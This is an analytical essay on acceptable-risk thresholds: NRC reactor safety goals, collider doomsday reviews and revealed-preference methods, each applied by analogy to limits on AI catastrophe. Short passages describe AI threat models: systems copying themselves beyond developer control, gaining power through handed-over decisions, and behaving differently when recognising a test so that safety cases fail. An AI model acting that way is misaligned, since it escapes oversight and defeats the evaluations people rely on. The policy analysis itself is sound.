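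The NRC reasoned that people living near a plant would have no special cause for concern at the 0.1% level, and added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. The choice of 0.1% was a policy judgement. Informed people could differ widely about the right number, as Starr's proposals alone show.

Both objectives limit the risk to an individual, regardless of how many other people would die in the same accident. The final policy dropped the extra weight for large accidents, so none of its health objectives limits the size of a disaster. In 1983 the NRC also excluded sabotage because it had no basis for measuring the risk. It has never set a goal for contaminated land, although its staff pointed to Chernobyl as evidence that contamination could be a major harm to society. The staff also warned that the yearly average can hide short periods of much higher risk, such as when operators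 lower the coolant level during a shutdown (NRC, 1998).

### From deaths to damaged fuel

To check the 5 × 10^-7 objective directly, an engineer has to estimate the chance that the fuel melts and the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, then fails. The engineer also has to forecast how much radioactive material escapes, the wind, the speed of the evacuation and the effect of the radiation on people. Each step adds uncertainty, and the later steps depend more on the surroundings than on the reactor.

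In 1987 the advisory committee recommended a hierarchy of targets, starting with the qualitative goals and ending with events inside the plant. The NRC supported the idea, and over the next decade its staff arrived at these working figures:

| What the target limits | Figure | What an engineer must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's risk of prompt death | 5 × 10^-7 a year | The reactor, containment, weather, evacuation and health effects |
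| Large early release of radioactivity | 10^-5 per reactor-year | The reactor and containment |
| Core damage | 10^-4 per reactor-year | The reactor and its safety systems |

Both the industry and the advisory committee supported the core-damage figure. The Atomic Industrial Forum had proposed it so that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island would happen about once in several decades across all expected reactors. In 1990, the NRC called the figure a very useful benchmark.

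The release target took longer to settle. The 1986 policy suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define a large release. In 1993, staff gave up trying to define one, having concluded that any definition combined with that frequency would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent. An industry guide then introduced a narrower event, a large early release, which staff defined as one that happens before people nearby can evacuate. In 1997, staff used existing risk assessments to work back from the prompt-death objective to a frequency of 10^-5 per reactor-year.

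The three figures fit together as follows:

1. Core damage happens with a probability of 10^-4 per reactor-year.
2. If one such accident in ten causes a large early release, the probability of a release is 10^-5.
3. If a release gives the average person within a mile a 5% chance of prompt death, that person's yearly risk is 5 × 10^-7.

The NRC had used the one-in-ten figure as a separate objective for containment. The 5% is the value that makes the last two targets consistent. Staff set no separate release target for cancer because they considered the prompt-death objective more restrictive.

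The intermediate targets made the goals usable because engineers can estimate the likelihood of core damage from plant drawings, maintenance records and component data, without predicting the weather. The core damage target is also the same at every site. Separate targets for preventing and containing accidents discourage designers from relying entirely on excellent cooling and neglecting the containment.

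Core damage is a good stand-in for disaster because, as Rasmussen's team found, a large release can happen only if the fuel in the core melts. Making core damage less likely therefore reduces the risk from every kind of accident that could cause a large release. Core damage also happens often enough across the world's reactors that estimates of its frequency can be roughly checked against experience.

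### Goals for rules, with no numerical test for each plant

The NRC compares mean risk estimates with its goals, which partly accounts for uncertainty. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that a plant's true core-damage frequency is 10^-5 and a 10% chance that it is 10^-3. The mean is about 1.1 × 10^-4, which exceeds the target even though the plant probably meets it easily. Staff must also consider the range of uncertainty and support the calculation with other arguments. Regulations still require several layers of protection, including emergency plans, whatever the calculated risk.

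In 1990 the commissioners decided against using the numerical objectives as licensing standards because risk assessments were still too uncertain. The plants in a sample they had reviewed appeared to do better than the health objectives required, so the commissioners were not protecting plants that would have failed. They wanted staff to use the goals to judge regulations for reactors in general. A licence would depend on whether the plant complied with those regulations and on a judgement about that plant and its site.

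The NRC uses the goals to help decide when existing plants need new equipment. Staff estimate how much a proposed requirement would reduce the frequency of core damage. A reduction of 10^-4 or more counts as clearly substantial, and staff then consider whether it justifies the cost. Staff also use the targets when a plant's owner asks to change the terms of its licence. If the plant's core-damage frequency is above 10^-4, they do not automatically close it, but they expect the change to reduce the frequency or leave it unchanged.

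A new rule has since given risk figures a larger role in licensing. The NRC published Part 53, a framework for licensing new reactors, on 30 March 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications*. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that applicants can still use the older routes. Risk assessment mostly supplements detailed technical requirements under those routes. Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* describes risk assessment as central to Part 53. Applicants under Part 53 propose their own overall measures of risk and the objectives their plants should meet, then demonstrate how the design protects the public.

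The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the NRC also changed an earlier proposal on health objectives and expanded the language on alternative ways of assessing risk. Part 53 is therefore closer to a compliance target than the 1986 policy was, although applicants propose the targets. AI companies also chose their own thresholds after the Seoul summit, but a reactor developer has to satisfy a regulator before it gets a licence.

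### Predicted and actual accidents

The world has about 440 power reactors. If each had a core-damage frequency of 10^-4 per year, the chance of a core-damage accident somewhere would be about 4.4% a year, or one accident every 23 years on average. The owner of one reactor could regard 10^-4 as a remote risk, but most people would live through several such accidents.

Those reactors and their predecessors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents have severely damaged the cores of five large power reactors: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

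| Record | Core-damage accidents | Approximate reactor-years | Observed rate | Expected at 10^-4 | Expected at Rasmussen's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3 | 20,000 | 1.5 × 10^-4 | 2 | 1 |
| United States | 1 | 5,000 | 2 × 10^-4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The observed rates are somewhat higher than the NRC's target and three or four times Rasmussen's estimate, but with so few accidents, chance could explain the difference. If accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, three in 20,000 reactor-years give a 95% confidence interval of about 3 × 10^-5 to 4 × 10^-4 per reactor-year, which includes both the target and Rasmussen's estimate.

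The result also depends on what is counted. Counting damaged reactors instead of accidents raises the worldwide rate to 2.5 × 10^-4. Some fuel also melted in smaller accidents at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, and including those three would double the count of accidents. Leaving out Chernobyl, whose reactor was of a type that Rasmussen's team did not study, would lower the rate.

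The Fukushima accident supports the reviewers' doubts about earthquakes and common-cause failures. One earthquake and the tsunami it caused disabled the power supplies of several reactors at once. An analyst who multiplied separate failure probabilities for each reactor would have concluded that three meltdowns in a few days were almost impossible.

Operating experience can show that a core-damage estimate of 10^-4 per reactor-year is roughly right, but it could not do so for an estimate of 10^-7. At 10^-7, 440 reactors would have one core-damage accident about every 23,000 years, so a century without an accident would be almost as likely if the true rate were 10^-6.

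### Russell's meltdown figure

In his interview with Whitworth, Russell started from an accepted meltdown risk of one in ten million a year. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is one in 10,000, a thousand times higher. Even the industry's goal for new reactors, which the NRC praised but refused to require, was one in 100,000. According to the NRC's history, risk estimates for new designs are at least ten times lower than those for operating reactors. A developer might estimate a risk near one in ten million for a particular design, but the NRC's benchmark would still allow far more.

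The one in ten million figure in WASH-1400 is the estimated yearly chance that a reactor has an accident that kills 100 or more people. Rasmussen's team expected most meltdowns to kill nobody, and it explicitly did not judge what risk was acceptable. The one in a million figure that Koch reports is also too low to be the chance of a meltdown, but it matches the NRC's abandoned target for a large release.

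Russell set the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times below the meltdown risk. With the corrected meltdown figure of 10^-4 a year, the same reduction gives a limit of 10^-5 to 10^-6 a year, a thousand times higher than the one he proposed. A limit of 10^-5 would allow 80,000 expected deaths a year worldwide, which makes a reduction of only 10 to 100 times even harder to defend.

The prompt-death objective offers a better comparison, because it limits a person's risk of being killed. Extinction would kill everyone, so the same objective would limit its probability to 5 × 10^-7 a year. That is fifty times Russell's one in 100 million, and it amounts to 4,000 expected deaths a year. This limit still treats the death of all humanity as no worse than eight billion separate deaths, because the NRC's health objectives place no extra weight on large disasters. Someone who thinks extinction is worse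 than that has reason to want a stricter limit, but would have to justify it with another argument.

Russell also said his limit on the probability of losing control of AI was in line with the requirements for reactors. But in 1990 the NRC refused to turn its numerical objectives into requirements, even though it had far better data on reactors than anyone has on AI takeover.

### What carries over to AI

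An AI regulator could similarly set a target for an earlier, more observable event. It might limit how often AI systems copy themselves to computers outside their developers' control, and compare that target with tests and real incidents. This target would miss some routes to disaster, whereas every large release from a reactor core involves melted fuel. An AI system could gain lasting power while staying on its developer's servers if people gradually handed over more decisions to it. A terrorist could use an obedient system to design a disease without the system escaping. The regulator would therefore need several targets, and couldn't be confident that they covered every route.

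Reactor engineers have drawings of the machine and long records of how its parts fail, yet Lewis and colleagues still considered the margins of error in WASH-1400 too narrow. AI developers can measure some failures, such as how often a filter lets through a dangerous request. But a capable AI system, unlike a pump, might behave differently because it is being tested, and people who want to misuse the system will look for whatever the filter misses. Much of the danger from AI is therefore more like sabotage than like a pump failure, and the NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it could not measure the risk.

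The way the NRC used its estimates after 1979 is easier to copy. An analyst may be able to show that one safeguard works better than another without knowing the total probability of disaster. Outside reviewers could check the comparison, and the regulator could use it to decide which safeguards to require.

The NRC's figure for core damage, 10^-4, is 200 times its figure for a neighbour's death, 5 × 10^-7. The difference comes from containment, distance, evacuation and the chance that a neighbour survives the release. No one could evacuate from a hazard that threatened the whole world. If a regulator set a target for losing control of AI, the corresponding factor would depend on how likely a loss of control was to end in extinction. Nobody has evidence about that likelihood comparable to the leak tests engineers can run on a containment building.

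## How physicists judged experiments that might have destroyed the world

Most people would survive even the worst reactor accident, but physicists have also had to judge experiments that might conceivably have killed everyone. These were the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and two particle colliders that started up in 2000 and 2008. Each time, physicists concluded that the experiment was safe and went ahead.

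### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

Physicists at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, considered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Fusion would release energy, which would heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion, so the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued against this possibility in a laboratory report of August 1946, a year after the Trinity test in New Mexico. Physicists at the laboratory had probably reasoned similarly before the test.

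Konopinski and his colleagues compared the energy that fusion would release in a mass of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. They didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made pessimistic assumptions. The loss still exceeded the gain at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, but only bombs far larger than any being considered could heat enough air to the most worrying temperatures. Even then, the physicists expected a further loss of energy to stop the reaction.

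They ended less confidently, saying that the reaction might conceivably spread in some more complicated way. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. They gave no probability of disaster.

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, that included a probability. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, recounts that Compton had reportedly decided to stop the test if the chance of catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also gives the limit as three in a million, but Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

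Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced Compton's figure of three in a million. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the wartime work. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent nevertheless thinks it shows roughly what risk Compton would have accepted, since Compton never corrected the article that reported it. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Tegmark's "Compton constant" for AI takes its name from this episode.

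### Strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, smashes gold nuclei together. In 1999, shortly before it was due to start, a reader asked in a letter to *Scientific American* whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that danger in his reply but mentioned another, strangelets, which he called "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a legal history of the dispute, traces the public alarm about strangelets to this reply. Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the possible disasters.

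They considered three:

- **Strangelets.** A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing "strange" quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A negatively charged one might absorb nuclei and grow until it had turned the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.
- **Black holes.** A collision might create a microscopic black hole that slowly swallowed the planet.
- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space might not be in its lowest energy state, and a violent enough collision might start a bubble of the lower state that expanded at the speed of light and destroyed everything in its path.

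### Counting nature's collisions

No engineer could draw a fault tree for these events, because nobody had ever seen any part of them happen. The physicists looked for natural versions of the experiment instead. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with each other and with stars, planets and moons for billions of years. The argument is simplest for vacuum decay, and Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, give the numbers:

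1. About 10^47 comparable collisions have taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now.
2. None of them caused vacuum decay, so the chance per collision is probably no more than about 10^-47.
3. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years.
4. Multiplying the two gives a chance of no more than 2 × 10^-36 that RHIC would cause vacuum decay.

The result is an upper bound. The true risk could be anywhere below it, including zero.

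Strangelets were harder to rule out. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron on the Moon about 10^28 times without destroying it. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so a strangelet created there would move at close to the speed of light and probably break up in the lunar soil. In a collider the two beams meet head-on, and a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to survive. Jaffe and colleagues therefore reduced their count of lunar collisions by a factor of a million. Their bound also depended on how closely a natural collision had to resemble one at RHIC to count.

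Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided the speed problem by considering cosmic rays that occasionally collide almost head-on in space, since any strangelet they made would be slow. The strangelet would drift in the surrounding gas until the gas formed a star, then consume the star in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From this rate, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet must be below 10^-19 per collision, or 2 × 10^-9 for each year of running RHIC.

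The table shows the bounds for ten years of running and the expected deaths if the risk equaled each bound. The world population was then about six billion.

| Analysis | Main assumption | Upper bound | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues | Iron collisions at lower energies are a fair test | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.12 |
| Jaffe and colleagues | Only collisions of very heavy nuclei with iron count, at lower energies | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |
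| Jaffe and colleagues | Only iron collisions at RHIC's energy count | 10^-5 | 60,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues | Only collisions of very heavy nuclei with iron count, at RHIC's energy | None | No limit |
| Dar and colleagues | A strangelet consumes a star quickly | 2 × 10^-8 | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues | A strangelet consumes a star very slowly | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |

Even the supernova bounds depended on an assumption about how long strangelets last. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that a strangelet might last long enough to start growing in the material around a collider, yet decay in space long before a star formed. They thought this contrived, but if it were true, the supernova evidence would give no bound.

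### Evidence that only survivors can see

Another weakness went unnoticed until RHIC had been running for five years. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such catastrophes are rare, because people can only observe a world in which they have survived. Even if vacuum decay destroyed most regions of space every 10,000 years, the few observers left would see no catastrophe in their past and might conclude that they were safe.

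For strangelets and black holes, physicists relied on the survival of objects whose destruction need not have killed us, such as other planets and very old stars. That does not work for vacuum decay, which would spread as a bubble at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it arrived. Instead, they used the date of the Earth's formation. If vacuum decay were common, few regions would last long enough to form planets late, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than once in a billion years. Assuming that natural collisions would cause such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators, they put the risk from accelerators below 10^-12 a year.

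Kent found an error in the first version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, which applied the argument about the Earth's age to catastrophes in general. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* he explained that a hazard that strikes only existing planets, such as an asteroid, does not make observers more likely to live on an early planet. Their later version relies on the Earth's age only for vacuum decay, which could destroy a region before its planets formed. Kent also objected to the factor of a thousand. Jaffe and colleagues' more cautious assumptions gave a factor of only ten, which would weaken the bound to 10^-10 a year.

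### The reviews of the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, collides protons at far higher energies than earlier machines. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC experimental programmes on the Earth, a billion on the Sun and 10^31 in the visible universe. They found "no basis for any conceivable threat".

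By then black holes were the main worry, and a black hole made by a cosmic ray might also pass through the Earth too fast to do harm. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with this in stages, each of which matters only if the one before it fails:

1. Microscopic black holes should evaporate almost instantly. Stephen Hawking predicted this in the 1970s, and basic quantum theory also implies that an object made from ordinary particles can decay back into them.
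2. If they did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes too, and electrical forces would have stopped them inside the Earth and the Sun, which have survived.
3. If they were both stable and uncharged, they would grow in one of two ways. Some would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before they harmed the Earth. Any that grew faster would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Astronomers know of such stars that are more than a billion years old.

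Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but at a conference in Oxford, Mangano put the chance of disaster below 10^-40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) later applied the same kind of astronomical test to a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC. That collider was still being planned, whereas Brookhaven reviewed RHIC when it was nearly ready to run.

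### Kent's limit of 10^-15 a year

Dar and colleagues called their result a "safe and stringent upper bound" and said it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this misreads the bound. At a risk of 2 × 10^-9 a year, the chance of destroying the Earth during those 500 million years would be about 63%.

Kent also objected that 2 × 10^-8 was not a small risk for the ten years RHIC was due to run. Multiplied by the world's six billion people, it allows 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, and argued that a gamble with the same expected loss is at least as bad. Alvaro De Rújula dismissed this multiplication as "absurd" in *New Scientist*. Häggström uses the same calculation to object to a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from an AI product.

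Kent then asked what limit would be consistent with British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk from a disposal site until it was below 10^-6 a year. Kent assumed an accident there would kill about five people. Extinction would kill roughly a billion times as many, so he concluded that it should be a billion times less likely. This gives a limit of at most 10^-15 a year, which is ten million times stricter than Russell's limit for AI.

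Kent's calculation depends on multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of deaths. The board's figures limited the risk to each individual, and a 10^-6 yearly chance of extinction would expose each person to a 10^-6 yearly risk of death. If only individual risk counted, the board's policy would allow a probability of extinction a billion times higher than Kent would. Most people would agree that killing everyone is worse than killing five, but a regulator can leave the size of an accident out of its numerical limits, as the NRC did in its health objectives.

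The limit becomes stricter still if future people count. Kent supposed that the Earth could support ten billion people at a time, each living a century, for another billion years. That makes 10^17 lives, so he lowered the limit to 10^-22 a year. He admitted that this step was controversial.

Some of the people making policy at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed an easier standard, the "asteroid test". Under this test, an artificial extinction risk would be acceptable if it was smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which Kent put at 10^-8 to 10^-9 a year. Russell's comparison between AI and asteroids follows the same reasoning. Kent was unconvinced, because an unavoidable natural risk does not entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one. Few people would excuse an industry for killing 10,000 bystanders a year on the grounds that far more people die of natural causes.

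### The physicists' reply, and Posner's alternative

Jaffe and colleagues answered that the bounds had never been central to their case. A strangelet disaster required four unlikely things: strange matter had to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it had to last long enough to do damage, its stable form had to be negatively charged, and a collision had to be able to produce such a lump. They used data from earlier experiments to estimate the probability of the last step. Each proton or neutron added to a clump multiplied the chance of forming it by about 0.02, and each strange quark by about 0.2. A dangerous strangelet might need 20 protons and neutrons and 22 strange quarks. This gave a probability of one strangelet in 10^46 collisions, or a chance of 2 × 10^-35 over RHIC's lifetime.

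This is a much stronger argument than the bounds, and Kent accepted that it might be defensible, but he complained that it differed from the case the public had heard. In the first version of their paper, the four reviewers wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised them, they removed the phrase and said they would not try to decide what probability was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new approval based on the revised paper, and in 2003 its website still directed readers to the original.

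In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, the American federal judge Richard Posner weighed catastrophic risks by cost-benefit analysis, counting a small chance of extinction among a collider's costs and the knowledge it produces as a benefit. HSE's value of £1.65 million for preventing a death can illustrate the method. Six billion lives would be worth about £10^16, so a risk of 2 × 10^-8 would cost about £200 million, a large amount for a physics experiment. Kent's limit of 10^-15 a year would cost only about £10 a year, which almost any experiment worth doing would justify. But if the 10^17 future lives count equally, the same limit costs about £165 million a year. Kent's limit therefore looks absurdly strict or fairly lenient depending mostly on how much future lives count.

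### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very small estimates have a problem that better data on strangelets would not remove. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The argument must be either sound or unsound, so the full probability has two parts:

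P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound, and it is the figure the report gives. Suppose that figure is 10^-9, that one argument of this quality in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster would be one in a thousand if this argument were flawed. The first term of the formula is then just under 10^-9, and the second is 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Lowering the reported figure to 10^-40 would barely change the total.

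An error rate of one in a thousand is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Dar and colleagues reached their bound of 2 × 10^-9 a year in about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The bound would then be roughly right only if the chance of disaster, given a flaw, were below about one in a million.

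Nuclear physicists have made such a mistake when the stakes were high. In 1954, bomb designers at Los Alamos predicted that the Castle Bravo test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The weak point in Ord and colleagues' argument is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, because nobody knows how to estimate it. A flaw in a safety argument does not show that the experiment is dangerous. An arithmetic error by Dar and colleagues, for example, would not make strangelets more likely to exist. A physicist who thinks a disaster was almost impossible before anyone wrote a safety report can set this probability extremely low, which keeps the total probability of disaster low. Ord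 and colleagues reply that such confidence needs an argument of its own. For the LHC to carry no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, even if its safety case had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. They thought this was too bold to assume without further support.

They also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than not dropping it, and the two risks cancel out.

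Ord and colleagues suggest using several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. For this reason they praise Giddings and Mangano for arguing in stages, though they did not think the LHC's safety report should settle the question. They also recommend having one team try to assess the risk objectively while a second team, acting as devil's advocates, tries to show that the danger is real. Kent had made a similar proposal in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, where he called even a one-in-a-million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the Earth is at stake.

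### Judging the number after seeing it

None of these physicists set an acceptable probability before calculating the risk, except Compton, if Buck's story is accurate. Kent thought nobody had even seriously examined what probability would be acceptable. Without a limit, the reviewers at Brookhaven could call a risk of one in 10,000 comfortable and then withdraw that description without changing their conclusion. Kent wanted society to agree on limits in advance, and experts with no stake in the experiment to help assess the risk. Koessler and colleagues also favour setting thresholds for AI in advance.

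### AI has no cosmic rays

Physicists could point to the Moon, which has survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions, but there is no comparable natural record of exposure to AI systems more capable than any that humans have built. Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation covers natural catastrophes and even an invasion by hostile robots from elsewhere in space, but they say it does not generally apply to disasters that become possible only when people develop a new technology.

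The nearest substitute for the cosmic-ray evidence is the record of AI systems already in use. If developers had released 1,000 equally dangerous models without a catastrophe, we could be 95% confident that the risk per model was below about 3 × 10^-3. Lowering that bound to 10^-8 would take about 300 million models. The cosmic-ray argument also works because many natural collisions are more energetic than those in the collider, whereas the next AI model is likely to be more capable than the last. And if the catastrophe is extinction, a record without one is subject to the selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom described.

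Estimates of the risk from AI are also much larger than those for the colliders. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, notes that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny". Errors in the argument matter less when the estimate is that large. Someone who estimates a 10% chance of extinction need not worry much about an error that adds one in a million.

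The problem returns when a developer claims to have met a very low limit. Suppose a safety case puts the risk from a new system at 10^-8, but reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the case is flawed. If it is, they put the chance of disaster at 10%, because many experts give estimates of around that for AI in general. The overall risk is then about 10^-3, which is 100,000 times the developer's figure. Three independent safety arguments of the same quality would lower it to about 10^-7, still ten times the developer's figure. But the arguments might not be independent. If all three relied on tests, and the system behaved differently when it recognised a test, they could all fail together.

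## Deriving a limit from risks that people already accept

Kent reached his limit of 10^-15 a year by taking a risk that British regulators already tolerated and scaling it up to extinction. Other starting points and scaling rules give limits from about 10^-4 to 10^-23 a year.

### A ceiling from individual risk

Because extinction would kill everyone, a limit on individual risk is also a ceiling on the probability of extinction. HSE's upper threshold for risk to the public gives a ceiling of 10^-4 a year, and its lower threshold gives 10^-6 a year.

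Dutch engineers get similar figures from a formula they developed for flood defences. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, another chapter of the university's textbook, gives it as

P_f ≤ β × 10^-4 / P_d|f

Here P_f is the yearly probability of the accident and P_d|f is the chance that the accident kills a given person. The baseline of 10^-4 is a young man's yearly risk of dying in traffic. The policy factor β adjusts the baseline for how freely people take the risk and what they get from it:

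| Activity | β | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain climbing | 100 | 10^-2 |
| Riding a motorcycle | 10 | 10^-3 |
| Driving a car | 1 | 10^-4 |
| Living where it may flood | 0.1 | 10^-5 |
| Living near a factory | 0.01 | 10^-6 |

Extinction kills everyone, so P_d|f is 1 and the limit is β × 10^-4. If AI is treated like the factory, whose neighbours neither choose the risk nor benefit from it, the limit is 10^-6 a year. The Dutch set the limit for flooding ten times higher because people get some benefit from living in a prosperous delta, and the same argument would give AI a limit of 10^-5 a year. The formula works less well for AI takeover. It would allow a takeover that killed half of humanity to be twice as probable as extinction, and it would set no limit on a takeover that killed nobody.

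Regulators are often stricter about hazards that do not exist yet. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10^-5 a year, a tenth of its upper limit for the public. HSE reasons that refusing permission costs little compared with making an existing neighbourhood safer. The same argument could apply to AI systems that nobody has built, although people who expect large benefits from AI would not consider refusal a small loss.

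These figures are only ceilings, for two reasons. AI could also kill people without killing everyone, and those deaths count towards the same individual risk. A limit on individual risk also does not depend on how many people are exposed. TU Delft gives the example of a car defect that has a 10^-5 chance per car of killing someone each year. Each car is equally dangerous however many are sold, but the defect kills one person a century if the manufacturer sells 1,000 cars and 100 people a year if it sells ten million. An extra yearly risk of 10^-6 shortens the average life by about a day, which few people would notice, but across the whole world it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year.

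### Starr's revealed preferences

The Dutch scale comes from accident statistics, on the assumption that they reflect what society considers acceptable. Chauncey Starr, who later proposed limits for reactors to the NRC, had used this method in his 1969 paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. He argued that society arrives at acceptable balances of benefit and risk by trial, error and correction. If so, an analyst can infer how much risk people accept for a given benefit from what they have accepted before. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences.

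Starr compared miners' accident rates with their wages. He then estimated the risks and the money value of various activities, some voluntary, such as skiing, and some largely involuntary, such as using electric power. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his three main findings:

- People accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.
- The risk of death from disease seems to act as a yardstick for the acceptability of other risks.
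- The acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit.

Starr did not apply these findings to extinction, but they can be combined to set a limit on its probability. People face a risk of death of about 10^-2 a year, mostly from disease. If that is the acceptable level for voluntary risks, the level for involuntary risks should be 1,000 times lower, or 10^-5 a year. Under the cube rule, if AI were ten times as beneficial as the technologies Starr studied, the acceptable risk would be 1,000 times higher, or 10^-2 a year. Aaronson would accept a one-time risk of up to 2 × 10^-2.

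Reanalysis of the data does not support the cube rule. When Otway and Cohen subtracted basic pay of $2 an hour from the miners' wages, the risk rose only in direct proportion to the extra pay. For the other voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8. Starr's curve for involuntary risks had four points, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because he had no figure for its benefit. The remaining three fitted a sixth power. Depending on the exponent, a tenfold benefit could therefore justify a risk 10 times, about 60 times or a million times higher. Multiplying a risk of 10^-5 by a million gives 10, which is impossible for a probability.

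The factor of 1,000 is not much more reliable, because the fitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks cross, so the ratio depends on the size of the benefit. The benefits are also hard to value. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would fall without it, while Otway and Cohen got no more than about $100 from the industry's output. Otway and Cohen concluded that the results were too sensitive to the assumptions, and noted that people who cited Starr often left out his caveats.

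Psychologists made a more basic objection, that people do not necessarily approve of the risks they put up with. Someone who drives to work on a dangerous road may have no other way to get there. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, describe surveys that asked people directly. Respondents generally thought that the current risks of most activities were too high, which suggests that markets and regulators had not balanced risks and benefits as people wanted. The surveys did support Starr's claim that people tolerate more risk from beneficial activities. But whether people chose a risk was only one factor in how much they tolerated, along with how familiar, controllable, well understood and fairly distributed it was, and whether it could cause a catastrophe.

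Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated a 1978 survey of this kind with a new group of Americans. Dread influenced their judgements more than in the original survey, and it was more closely tied to a lack of choice and control. Extinction from AI would be an extreme case of a dreaded risk that people can neither choose nor control, so accident statistics for cars and power stations probably overstate how much of this risk people would accept.

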